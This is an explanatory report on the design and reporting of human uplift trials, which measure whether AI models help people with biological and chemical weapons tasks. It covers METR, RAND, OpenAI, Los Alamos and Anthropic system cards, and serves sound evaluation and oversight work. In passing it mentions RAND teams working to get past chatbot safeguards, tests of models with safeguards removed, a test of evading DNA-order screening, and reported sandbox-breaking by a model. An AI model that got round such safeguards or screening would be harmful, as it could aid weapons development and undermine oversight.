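Small samples make people easy to identify. In the Active Site trial, about 18% of participants came from outside science and engineering, and about 19% were not undergraduates. If those traits were unrelated, about five of the 153 people would have had both. Splitting these five by trial arm and by morning or afternoon session would leave about one person in each group. Participants shared a laboratory for eight weeks, so they could probably recognise one another in a file with these details, even without names. The smaller file described above leaves out background and session, which removes most of this risk.

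Chat logs are harder to share because they can contain hazardous advice as well as personal details. Somebody would also have to screen roughly 65,000 prompts before release, since people in the AI arm averaged 23 prompts a day and attended about 37 sessions each. But some of the study's findings depend on the logs. Without them, outsiders can't check how often the AI models gave wrong DNA sequences or whether a second reader would have judged the answers the same way.

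Often a second team can't get the same AI system either. The students in the GPT-4 study used a version that OpenAI describes as equivalent to one it offered to software developers, so another team could in principle have repeated the student half of the study. The experts used the research version, which was available only during the experiment and only to people OpenAI had vetted. The experts showed the larger gain, and most of the later argument was about their results, so nobody can replicate the most important result without OpenAI's help. The Active Site study used models without safety classifiers, which also requires a developer's cooperation. In both studies, a company with an interest in the result can decide who gets to repeat the work.

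Models may also become unavailable before a second team is ready. According to METR, setting up and running the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, and four new frontier models launched during the trial. If another team had started work when the paper appeared in February 2026 and also needed a year to prepare, its first participants would have begun about 20 months after Active Site's. Every model in the original AI arm would have had to remain available until then.

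Replication can also expose more people to hazardous tasks. This concern helped keep the GPT-4 study small, and OpenAI noted that similar studies by other developers would increase the number of people exposed. Researchers therefore have good reason to learn as much as they can from existing data before repeating such a study. This reason is much weaker for studies that use harmless tasks, such as Active Site's.

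### The same model or a newer one

Repeating a study with a newer model tests something different from the original, though people often call any second study a replication. The Active Site trial tested whether the leading models of mid-2025 helped novices. A 2027 trial of that year's leading models could find large uplift, and both results could be correct.

METR gives uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of what a future trial might find. Suppose that in a second trial of the same size, 6.6% of the internet arm completed the core tasks, as before, but 21.6% of the AI arm did. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a large difference between the two trials. The obvious explanation is better models, but the new participants might also have been more capable, or the staff might have set up the laboratory differently. Random assignment doesn't rule out these other explanations,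 because it makes the arms comparable only within a trial.

People may also have become better at using AI. METR points out that trials like this measure the combined effect of what a model can do and how well participants use it. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, and *Principles and Guidelines* lists shifting user baselines and uneven experience with AI among the difficulties that came up. So even repeating the study with the original models would not recreate the conditions of 2025.

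A three-arm trial could separate some of these explanations. One arm would have only the internet, one the internet and the 2025 models, and one the internet and the new models. If only the people with the new models did much better than the internet-only arm, the new models would probably be the reason. If people with the 2025 models did just as well, either the first trial had missed real uplift or people had since learned to get more out of the same models. That result would cast doubt on Active Site's finding in a way that a trial with only new models could not.

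Two trials of the same model can also disagree by chance. If the true success rates at cell culture were the ones Active Site observed, 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, an identical trial would have slightly less than a 50% chance of finding a significant difference. The gains measured in two such trials would differ by more than 10 percentage points over a third of the time. A significant result in one trial and a non-significant result in the other would be weak evidence that the trials conflict, so readers should compare the estimates and their intervals instead.

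When studies differ in many ways at once, it is almost impossible to tell why their results disagree. The 2024 RAND study concluded that language models did not increase access to information about biological attacks, while OpenAI thought that its research model might. OpenAI's possible explanations include its use of a research version of GPT-4, a larger sample, a different scoring rubric, shorter sessions, and individuals instead of teams. Any of these could explain the difference, so neither study tests the other's result. Nor do Zhang and the Active Site trial test each other's results, since Zhang used computer-based problems and the trial used laboratory work.

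### Partial remedies

Archived access would let others repeat a study after the model it used is withdrawn. A developer could keep a frozen copy of each model used in an uplift study, along with its hidden instructions and safeguard settings, and let vetted teams use it for a fixed number of years. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the model's files at the time of the study, so that an auditor could later check that the copy matches the original. The archive would not preserve everything, because a model with web search would find different pages two years later. The arrangement would work only if someone other than the developer has a say in who gets access.

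METR proposes a new trial about every six months, or a continuous trial that recruits people as new models come out. This would give policymakers fresher evidence than a single trial can. But if each round tested only the latest models, nobody would replicate the results. Keeping one archived model from the previous round would solve this, and METR says adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants. The extra arm would still need enough people to give a useful answer.

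A controlled data room is a secure site or computer system where approved researchers can analyse sensitive records but can take away only summary results. It would suit chat logs and written answers, since a reviewer could recode the conversations and publish counts of errors without releasing any text. The usual privacy rules would need adjusting, because they often bar the release of counts below about ten, which would block the primary result of the Active Site trial (four successes against five).

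A team that can't share its data can share synthetic data, which are invented records with the same columns as the real file. Outsiders can use them to confirm that the code runs and does what the paper describes. They can also test the method by generating 1,000 simulated trials in which AI has no effect and checking that the code reports significant uplift in no more than about 5% of them. These checks would catch many programming mistakes, but they can't show whether the real data support the published result.

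These remedies do not make a small study larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate in the internet arm, a trial using Active Site's test would need roughly 280 people per arm, nearly four times Active Site's total enrollment. One laboratory would struggle to handle so many people, but four could follow the same registered protocol, randomize their own participants and combine the results. If three sites found uplift and one did not, the team could also look for differences in equipment or recruitment that a single-site trial could not reveal.

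Finding staff may be harder than finding money. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two benchmarks for AI models. Four sites might cost up to four times as much as one, though they could share the work of designing and piloting the tasks. The post identifies a shortage of skilled people, especially in running the operations, as the larger barrier. A shared protocol would need a skilled team at every site, and the sites would have to agree on details as small as how much plasmid to give each participant, since a difference could change how many people passed.

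## Comparing published studies against a reporting checklist

Before anyone repeats a study, which could take a year, a reader can check in an hour whether its report contains enough information to judge it. Medical reviewers use a checklist for this, but uplift research has no settled one. Five documents cover parts of what it would need, but four of them are mainly about something else, and nobody has tested the fifth.

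### What the checklists were made for

CONSORT 2025 is the latest version of the checklist that the five journals in the COMPare study endorsed. It has 30 items for reports of randomised trials, mostly in medicine. The items include the registry entry and its date, the location of the protocol and analysis plan, the outcomes set in advance, and any important changes after the trial began. These apply equally to an uplift study, but CONSORT has no items on AI models, their safeguards or people's experience with chatbots.

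CONSORT-AI (2020) extends the 2010 CONSORT checklist with 14 items for clinical trials of AI systems. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, these items cover the algorithm's version, its training data, the policy on updates and how people worked with the system. Because CONSORT was updated in 2025, a team that follows CONSORT-AI also needs the newer checklist. CONSORT-AI is meant for tools that clinicians are supposed to use, so it gives little guidance on reporting safeguards that participants try to get around, or tasks too dangerous to publish.

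*STREAM (ChemBio)* is more relevant. Its 28 criteria, drafted with feedback from 23 outside experts, cover reports of chemical and biological tests of AI models. But the criteria are designed for benchmarks, and *STREAM* states that meeting them is not sufficient for an uplift study. An appendix offers provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. *Principles and Guidelines* says that *STREAM* explicitly excludes such trials. That is slightly too strong, because the appendix discusses them, but it has no criteria that a reader could score.

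RAND's 2025 recommendations cover the design, implementation, execution and documentation of many kinds of AI evaluation. As STREAM summarises them, they include registering the analysis in advance, specifying prompting techniques and computing budgets, and giving baseline scores for comparison. Registration and baselines transfer easily to an uplift study. Prompting techniques are harder to specify, because participants usually write their own prompts.

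*Principles and Guidelines*, published in May 2026, sets out 33 guidelines, the only set designed specifically for randomised trials of AI access. It states that they still need expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them to evaluate existing research. Scores given before then can help a reader organise questions about a study, but they should not be treated as a verdict on it.

### Where the checklists differ

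All five documents support registration or a close equivalent, but their criteria differ. CONSORT 2025 calls for the registry number and date. Guideline 4 also calls for a public protocol and analysis plan with a version history. STREAM accepts confidential registration with a third party, which suits a study whose plan would be hazardous to publish better than guideline 4 does.

CONSORT 2025 calls for studies to report every primary and secondary outcome set in advance, while guideline 26 requires a single primary outcome or a justified composite. STREAM instead calls for the scores that would indicate a dangerous capability.

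CONSORT 2025 asks for enough detail about a treatment to let others repeat it, but it doesn't mention model versions. CONSORT-AI does, and STREAM goes further by requiring a report to give the exact version tested and the safeguards that were on. In its template, STREAM also asks how that version differed from the one the public received.

The largest gap in the older checklists concerns participants' AI training and experience. Several people interviewed for STREAM said that results in the AI arm depend heavily on how well participants use AI tools. They had seen participants use the AI less than expected, but also rely on it so much that they neglected the internet. According to the appendix, reports should describe both the training and participants' earlier experience. One suggestion in the appendix is to train both arms, because a course given only to the AI arm might also teach some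 biology. Under Guidelines 12 and 33, teams should also measure AI skill before random assignment.

The documents also differ on changes to the plan. CONSORT 2025 allows them if the report gives reasons. Guideline 18 prohibits changes to the scoring during a study, but says that a team that has to make one should report both the original and the revised analysis. This exception is more useful than the ban, which would have forced Active Site to keep a virus threshold that its own staff apparently could not reach. STREAM has little on this, though it lets developers change a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change.

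### Twelve questions for a reader

The questions below combine the parts of these documents that matter most for an uplift study.

| | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the report identify a registration made before the first participant started? | CONSORT 2025; RAND 2025; guideline 4 |
| 2 | Does it name one primary outcome and say how the team scored it? | CONSORT 2025; guideline 26 |
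| 3 | Does it define the participants and say how the team recruited them? | STREAM, appendix; guidelines 10 and 20 |
| 4 | Does it describe their earlier experience with AI and any training? | STREAM, appendix; guideline 33 |
| 5 | Does it name the exact AI models and versions? | CONSORT-AI; STREAM |
| 6 | Does it say which safeguards were on? | STREAM |
| 7 | Does it say how the team kept AI out of the comparison arm and checked that this worked? | STREAM, appendix; guideline 13 |
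| 8 | Does it say whether the scorers knew who had AI? | CONSORT 2025; guideline 16 |
| 9 | Does it give every outcome for each arm, with a measure of uncertainty? | CONSORT 2025; guideline 2 |
| 10 | Does it list changes to the plan, with results under both versions? | CONSORT 2025; guidelines 4 and 18 |
| 11 | Can readers see the tasks and scoring criteria? | STREAM; guideline 22 |
| 12 | Can readers get individual results and any analysis code? | guideline 22 |

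The team that wrote the 33 guidelines would probably object to a list this short, because it rejects partial versions on the grounds that the guidelines depend on one another. For example, registration gives weak protection if researchers don't then report every outcome. This is a good reason not to design a study from 12 questions. It matters less for someone deciding how far to trust a finished report, who needs to find the serious gaps quickly and can follow them up.

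### Scoring an answer that is missing

STREAM gives a report one point, half a point or no points for each criterion. It counts a report as open enough for independent scrutiny only if the report fully satisfies all 28 criteria. For a shorter list, the labels "yes", "partly", "not reported" and "withheld for safety" are more informative than points.

"Withheld for safety" should apply only if the report says what the team left out and why. If a team omits its rubric without comment, the score is "not reported", even if a reader can guess the reason. The score should also record whether anyone has checked the withheld material. An omission backed by an attestation can be scored "withheld, checked" and treated like a yes, as in STREAM. Without an attestation, the score is "withheld, unchecked", which is neither a pass nor a failure, and readers have to trust the team on any conclusion that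 depends on the missing material.

This category should be rare outside questions 11 and 12. Disclosing a registration date or who knew which arm each participant was in is not dangerous. The model's name is a harder case, because a team could argue that naming the more helpful of two chatbots would send attackers to it. Even then, the report could give each chatbot's scores on public benchmarks to show readers how capable it was.

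For registration, "not reported" means that the paper doesn't mention one, and an additional label, "not found", means that the reader also searched the registries and found no entry. The reader should note which registries they searched and on what date. Neither label proves that no entry exists, since an AsPredicted entry can stay private indefinitely.

Question 10 covers deviations from the plan, and a team that never wrote a plan has none to report. Scoring the question "not applicable" would make that team's report look cleaner than one from a team that registered a plan and then disclosed five changes. The better score is "not reported", with a note that there was no plan.

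STREAM counts only what appears in a single document, so that readers of a system card don't have to hunt for information. Research papers routinely put protocols and code elsewhere, so it is fair to count anything a paper links to if the link works. Two people should score each report separately and publish any disagreements. Five people tested a late draft of STREAM's criteria on two recent reports, and its team then had to clarify the wording.

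### RAND's red-team study

RAND's 2024 study, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, is among the earliest public comparisons and shows how much can depend on one unanswered question. According to Walsh, RAND recruited 15 teams of three to play attackers and gave each team one of four goals to achieve with biology. Every team had internet access. For each goal, one team also had a chatbot, and another had a different chatbot. Outside experts then scored the written plans.

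The main comparison covered 12 of the teams, four of which had only the internet. The scores did not differ significantly between teams with and without a chatbot, and the experts judged no plan likely to succeed. RAND concluded that the chatbots did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh thinks RAND may have overstated this, because the study tested only whether people could write a plan.

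The small number of teams is an even bigger problem for the conclusion. Each team wrote its plan together, so the study had 12 results to compare, not 36. With eight teams against four, an ordinary two-sided test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.9 standard deviations. Few things that help people write plans have an effect that large. The result is therefore weak evidence that the chatbots made no difference, though the experts' low opinion of all the plans is still informative.

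Partway through the study, RAND's researchers noticed that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. They added a "black cell", a team very experienced with language models, which scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding teams. The researchers took this as a sign that the people in a team mattered more than access to a chatbot.

That inference relies heavily on three people. The members of the black cell were also good at interpreting academic papers, so their score could reflect general research skill, skill with chatbots, or both. To separate these, RAND would have needed equally skilled teams with and without a chatbot. The result is also consistent with the more worrying possibility that chatbots help considerably once people know how to use them, which is why the checklist includes question 4.

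In an interim report in October 2023, RAND had written that chatbots offered guidance that could help someone plan a biological attack, though not explicit instructions for making a weapon. The final conclusion is consistent with this, because the interim report described what the chatbots wrote, while the final report compared plans made with and without them. A chatbot's guidance can be useful and still be no better than what a team would find with a search engine.

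RAND deserves some credit under question 10 of the checklist for disclosing that it added a team and why. It also reported that safety features were on (question 6). But the study fails question 5 because RAND did not name either chatbot, so readers cannot tell whether these were the strongest models of the time or repeat the study with the same ones.

### Four later studies compared

The table applies the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 study and three studies published since. A dash marks an unscored question, which is different from "not reported".

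| Question | GPT-4 study (2024) | Los Alamos pilot (2025) | Active Site trial (2026) | Zhang (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | – |
| 2. Primary outcome | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | – |
| 3. Participants | Yes | Partly: no individual backgrounds | Yes | Yes |
| 4. AI experience and training | – | Not reported | Yes | Partly: main text says only that some had experience |
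| 5. Model versions | Partly: research version not identified | Partly: product name but no dates | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Safeguards | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| 7. AI kept out of comparison arm | – | Partly: staff observed participants | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Scorers' knowledge | Yes | Not reported | Yes | – |
| 9. Every outcome, with uncertainty | Partly: no p-value for total accuracy | Partly: counts without intervals | Yes | Partly: overall rate not fully explained |
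| 10. Changes to the plan | Not reported: no plan | Not reported: no plan | Partly: results under new rules only | Partly: lists changes |
| 11. Tasks and scoring | Withheld, unchecked | Yes | Yes | Partly: some benchmarks are private |
| 12. Individual results and code | Partly: data but no code mentioned | Yes | Partly: code but no participant file named | – |

Some of these scores are debatable. OpenAI described its research model's behaviour quite fully, so another reader might give it a yes for question 5. A generous reader could give the Los Alamos pilot a "partly" for question 2, because the pilot defines success.

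The pilot does best on question 12. Its report includes a table with one row for each of the ten participants, showing which days they passed on each attempt. According to the text, one more person in the internet group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two in total, but the total is given as three. The table shows that two people succeeded on the second attempt, so the total is right, which readers could not have worked out from the text alone.

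The pilot does worse by its own standards on question 3. *Measuring skill-based uplift* recommends recording as much as possible about each participant's background, but it reports little about its own ten participants except that all were laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work.

### What the table supports about practice over time

Reporting of the AI systems seems to have improved. RAND left its chatbots unnamed in 2024, while both 2026 papers name the models and report when new ones became available. Both also describe measures meant to keep AI out of the comparison condition. Zhang's team, for example, logged every use of AI on its platform and acknowledged that participants might still have used AI elsewhere.

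The case for a general improvement is much weaker. The Los Alamos pilot appeared almost two years after the GPT-4 study but did not report its safeguards or whether the scorers knew which arm each participant was in, while OpenAI had reported both. A ten-person pilot usually has a less detailed report than a trial with 153 participants, so the differences in the table may reflect size and budget more than date. Only the Active Site trial has a confirmed registration, which shows that a team can register a long and complicated uplift study but does not establish a trend.

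The better reports also come from a small group of people. Luca Righetti is the corresponding author of STREAM and a senior author of the Active Site trial. Seth Donoughe and Samira Nedungadi helped write STREAM and co-authored Zhang's paper. It is encouraging that people who write standards try to meet them, but their papers are poor evidence that the standards have spread. A checklist built partly from STREAM may also favour studies by people who share its priorities.

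Judging the 2024 studies by standards published later would be unfair, but some of the gaps are harder to excuse. Economists and psychologists already had public registries, and CONSORT-AI had covered model versions since 2020. The table also leaves out studies that never produced a full public report, and including them would almost certainly make overall reporting look worse.

### Why a high score does not make a study valid

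This kind of checklist measures what a team disclosed. STREAM acknowledges that a report could meet its standard even if the underlying tests were badly flawed. A trial with eight participants could easily get 12 yeses and still be too small to detect anything but a near-perfect effect.

*Principles and Guidelines* treats transparency as one of five separate requirements. The others are that the outcome measures the right ability, that AI access caused the difference, that the result applies beyond the people and tasks studied, and that the statistics can support the conclusion. A strength in one cannot make up for a gap in another, so counting the "yes" answers would be misleading. It is better to check which questions a report fails and whether its main claim depends on them.

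The Active Site trial has ten yeses and two partial answers, by far the best record in the table. Still, too few participants succeeded to show whether AI doubled a low success rate. A study can also earn a yes despite a weakness in its methods. Hong and colleagues describe participants' earlier experience with AI, which satisfies question 4, but the baseline surveys took place at the fifth session, after random assignment, when the AI arm had already been working with the models. If the surveys asked about AI skills or attitudes, the earlier sessions could have changed the answers. Guideline 33 calls for collecting such data before assignment for this reason.

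Zhang's paper openly describes how people came to work with or without AI, which raises a concern that none of the 12 checklist questions would reveal. The ten participants who answered most of the study's questions alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order instead of being randomly assigned for each task. They chose their tasks from a shared spreadsheet that showed the starting condition, so a participant could have avoided starting a hard task without AI. There is no sign that anyone did, but random assignment would have removed the possibility.

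Payment raises a similar problem. Zhang's team argues that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers. That is reasonable, but the same arrangement gave participants little reason to keep searching when a question was difficult. STREAM's appendix recommends payment that makes participants about as motivated as a determined attacker. If people without AI gave up sooner than an attacker would, the study could overstate uplift. Bonuses would encourage effort but also increase the temptation to cheat, so a team that offers them needs stronger checks on AI use.

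Task difficulty matters as much as motivation. *Measuring skill-based uplift* argues that almost nobody should be able to complete a good task without AI, and acknowledges that its own task was too easy, because three of the five people in the internet group finished it. Even if all five people with AI had finished, a one-sided Fisher's exact test would have given a p-value of about 0.22, so the pilot could not have shown a significant difference in completion rates. In Active Site's study, the core tasks were so hard that almost nobody in either arm completed them. Disclosure cannot fix a task of the wrong difficulty, so teams have to check the difficulty by piloting the task on people from the population they plan to study.

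A low score doesn't show that a study's conclusion is wrong. The Los Alamos team's observation about imaginary red buttons is useful whether or not anyone registered the pilot. The most worrying gaps are those that could have produced the claimed result. For a claim of no uplift, these usually concern safeguards, AI training and the range of effects the data allow. For a claim of large uplift, they are more likely to concern the comparison arm's effort, the choice of outcome and whether the scorers knew who had AI.

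## Reading developers' accounts of their own trials

A developer usually reports its own uplift trial in a few paragraphs of a system card, which can run to more than 200 pages. This account can matter more than a research paper because the company uses the trial to decide how to release a model. The twelve checklist questions apply to it too. A reader should also look for the statistical test, the threshold for concern and when the company set that threshold.

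The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) covers seven developers. It lists one trial, by Anthropic, and none by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It omits OpenAI's 2024 study, so it apparently covers only the models that were current at the time. It also doesn't show what the other six companies have done since. Anthropic has continued to report trials, and its system cards show what such accounts tend to include and omit.

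The Claude 4 system card of May 2025 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

### Two trials from 2026

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes a trial in which biologists wrote a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders counted critical failures, meaning errors that would each ruin the procedure. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, describes a trial in which chemists worked on a weapons scenario. The table shows what the text of each card reports about its trial.

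| | Virology trial (Mythos Preview) | Chemistry trial (Mythos 5) |
|---|---|---|
| People per arm | 6 with internet only, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, 12 with Mythos Preview | 3 with internet only, 7 with Mythos 5 |
| Who they were | PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise | Chemists with PhDs |
| Measure | Critical failures, out of 18 | Rating on an uplift scale |
| Averages | 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6; none for internet only | Not given |
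| Spread | Not given | Not given |
| Test | Not named | Not named |
| Model version | Early version, safeguards removed | Early version, safeguards removed |
| Threshold | Average below 1.8 failures; date not given | Not given |
| Graders | Not identified | External experts; unclear whether they knew the arms |
| Registration | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Both accounts give the size of each arm. Removing the newest model's safeguards kept refusals from hiding much of what it could do, but Anthropic does not say whether safeguards were also removed for the Opus 4.6 arm. If they were not, refusals could explain part of the gap between 6.6 and 4.3.

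Anthropic writes that people with Mythos Preview produced "significantly better protocols" than the internet arm, and that Mythos 5 gave "significant uplift" to the chemists. It names no test and gives no p-value, so readers can't tell whether "significant" means statistically significant or just large. With groups of 12 and six people, an ordinary two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. With groups of seven and three, the difference must be at least about 2.2 standard deviations. A null result from either trial would therefore have been weak evidence that the model was safe.

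In an earlier virology trial of the same kind, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the 6.6 averaged by people using the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the earlier participants had four days to finish instead of three, though everyone had 16 hours of working time. Either the extra day mattered or averages from groups of ten vary by about one failure for other reasons. The improvement of 2.3 failures with Mythos Preview is therefore less impressive than it looks.

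Anthropic also leaves out details about the comparison arms. It measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. An internet arm in 2026 matches that baseline only if the company blocks chatbots and AI search summaries, and it doesn't mention any blocking in its account of the virology trial. In the chemistry trial, the graders used a scale designed to rate how much a model helped, and Anthropic doesn't explain how they applied it to people who had no model.

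### Recovering the uncertainty

Readers can sometimes work out more than an account states. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. If each count is a whole number, these facts and the average of 4.3 imply a standard deviation of between about 0.9 and 2.5 for the 12 people in the arm. (This range allows for both readings of "all but two", which could refer to this arm or to the whole trial.) Even with a standard deviation of 2.5, a 95% interval for the average would extend only about 1.6 failures either side, down to 2.7, so the arm clearly missed the threshold of 1.8.

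It is less clear whether 1.8 was the right threshold. A single critical failure ruins the procedure, so an attacker needs a protocol with none, and an average doesn't show how many people wrote one. Anthropic reports that nobody produced a complete protocol. But even if 22% of people like the participants could write one with the model's help, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 12 did. The result is therefore evidence against a high success rate, but only weak evidence against a rate of one in ten.

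The effect of AI access is harder to work out because the text doesn't give the internet arm's average, which readers would need to calculate the difference, the ratio or a p-value.

Other accounts may give a spread but no sample sizes. In an invented example, a developer reports that people with AI scored 60 ± 12 out of 100 and people without it scored 30 ± 12, an uplift of 2.0 times. The uncertainty in that uplift depends on what "± 12" means. It could be the standard deviation of people's scores or the standard error of each group's average. The standard error describes how precisely the trial measured the average, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people in the group.

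If it is the standard error, a common approximation works as follows:

1. Divide each standard error by its average: 12/60 = 0.2 and 12/30 = 0.4.
2. Combine them: √(0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.45. This is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm.
3. Multiply by 1.96 for a 95% interval, which gives about 0.88, and convert back from logarithms: e^0.88 ≈ 2.4.
4. Divide and multiply the ratio by that number: 2.0/2.4 ≈ 0.8 and 2.0 × 2.4 = 4.8.

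The table gives the interval under other readings of the same report.

| Meaning of "± 12" | People per arm | Approximate 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | Not given | 0.8 to 4.8 |
| 95% margin around each average | Not given | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| Standard deviation | 25 | 1.7 to 2.4 |

Under the first reading, AI may have made no difference. If the developer's threshold was a threefold gain, only the last row would rule out a gain that large. A reader who knows that "± 12" is a standard deviation also needs the sample size to choose between the last two rows. If the card gave only "2.0 times", without a spread, the reader couldn't calculate any of these intervals.

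### Expert judgement in place of trials

Besides the two cards already described, Anthropic reported uplift trials in its cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Its more recent cards rely more on other evidence.

Anthropic ran only automated tests on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, saying that human trials were unnecessary because the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. But Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on those tests, or slightly better. Part of the evidence that it was weaker came from a protein-design project, which Mythos 5 completed in its only run and Opus 5 failed to complete in two. If the models were equally good and only one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was Mythos 5's. Anthropic's judgement mattered because Opus 5 received the same level of protection as an older model, Opus 4.8, while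 the public version of Mythos 5 had additional restrictions on biology.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states a general policy that the company may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. The card still lists "expert red teaming and uplift trials" among its methods (in red teaming, people probe a model for dangerous abilities). But the human results it reports come from experts' ratings, a new exercise with Anthropic's own science fellows, and a planning exercise on a defensive problem in plant biology. None included people working without AI. The card is also inconsistent about the model version, since an introductory passage states that all the evaluations used the final version, but the methods passage describes an earlier one for the human work.

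Expert ratings can vary widely, and with only three judges, one unusual judge makes a large difference. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero.

The planning exercise paired biologists with people skilled at using AI, and compared teams whose biologist specialised in plant disease with teams whose biologist did not. In June, two of the three generalist teams using Mythos 5 outscored all three specialist teams. If expertise made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. In September, with Mythos 5.1 and only five teams, the specialists scored slightly higher. Anthropic took both results as signs that the model largely makes up for missing expertise. That may be true, but no teams worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how far apart specialists and generalists would have been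 without the model.

Graders instead estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. Their June estimates for Mythos 5 ranged from 40 to 95 working days. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes newer figures from the November card for Mythos 5.2, which gives 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The tasks were different from those in June, so the lower figures don't mean that the models got worse. In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 people in one and 14 in the other also said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. None of them had tried, and a trial with a comparison arm would replace such guesses with measurements.

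Expert judgement can still be useful. METR points out that trials with experts are much harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success in novel research is harder to define. An expert can also notice a single fatal mistake in a plan, which an average score may not reveal. Expert ratings are most useful alongside a trial, or when the company has committed in advance to what a given rating would mean.

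### Thresholds and missing trials

In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic committed to treating the experts' ratings as a sign that the model could help create novel weapons if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the top score. None of them did. The threshold for the company's overall decision is vaguer, because it depends on whether the model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short too, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed its answer.

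Developers can also change thresholds between cards. One automated test, covering ten pathogens, measures whether a model can get past the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. In June and July, Anthropic defined "high concern" as evading every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, it required success for all ten pathogens on all methods, which is far harder. The passage describing the test mentions an update to a different benchmark but not this change. Mythos 5.1 succeeded only once, so it would probably have missed the old threshold as well. Readers would have to compare the two cards to notice the change, and if a developer changed the threshold for a one-off trial, there would be no earlier card to compare.

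A missing trial is even harder to spot. A system card covers one released model, so it has no obvious place for a trial of an abandoned version, a pilot whose task proved too easy, or a trial that finished after the release. Any of these omissions might be innocent, but a company could also leave out a trial because its result was unwelcome. Outsiders can't count the missing trials without a register of all trials begun.

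Readers can more easily notice a missing trial when a developer has run the same one on earlier models. Anthropic ran its virology protocol trial for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but the trial is absent from the list of evaluations for Mythos 5. Anthropic probably had a harmless reason, since it already treated the model as able to help with known weapons and another trial would probably not have changed its safeguards. The company also listed several automated tests that it dropped from the Mythos Preview card and explained why. It could similarly state how many human trials it began on each model and how many appear in the card.

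### Release schedules

METR estimates that a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. In 2026, for example, Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 on 22 September. An eight-week trial that began when the first card was published would have ended five weeks after the second.

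Anthropic's virology trial was short because participants wrote protocols instead of working in a laboratory. It also saved time by testing an early version of the model, which is reasonable if the early and final versions have similar abilities. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on automated tests as evidence of this similarity. For Mythos 5, it acknowledged that it had not directly compared the version without safeguards with the final one.

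The METR post proposes that companies keep using quick benchmarks for each model, rather than run a long trial before every release. Separate, deeper trials would check whether those benchmarks predict what people can do. This works only if a company can respond to a bad result after release. It can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. The proposal also allows a few months of higher risk while a trial runs, which may be too long if the possible harm is severe.

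METR recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, and thinking in advance about which results would trigger their use. A short gap between the last result and the release suggests that the company was under time pressure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports state how long the company allowed for interpreting its results, since a trial can't influence a decision that the company has already made.

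### Reasons for saying little

Developers have four plausible reasons to keep these accounts short, and none of them justifies leaving out basic statistics.

- **Hazard.** Anthropic has promised to publish key information about its evaluations, apart from sensitive details. Tasks, rubrics and answers may qualify. The internet arm's average number of failures does not, especially as the card already gives the averages for people with AI.
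- **Cost.** Human trials are expensive, which is a fair reason to run fewer of them. Once a company has paid for one, it has the individual scores, and reporting a standard deviation costs almost nothing.
- **Speed.** A team may not have time to write a full paper before a release. It can still publish a table with the card and add a longer account a month later, with a date on each version.
- **Commercial secrecy.** A company may want to hide how it trained a model or got the best performance from it. Competitors would learn little from the size of a comparison arm or the name of a statistical test.

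Anthropic gives another reason why some accounts are brief. If it has already applied the safeguards that a dangerous model would need, it may spend less time assessing whether the model crossed the threshold. This makes sense for its own decision about safeguards, but governments and other developers may still want to know how much the model helped people.

### What outsiders can demand

Outside evaluators mostly get the access a developer agrees to give them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design, which ran the planning exercises, among those that tested the model before release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Checking a developer's trial, unlike testing a model, requires the individual scores,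 the plan and the graders' notes.

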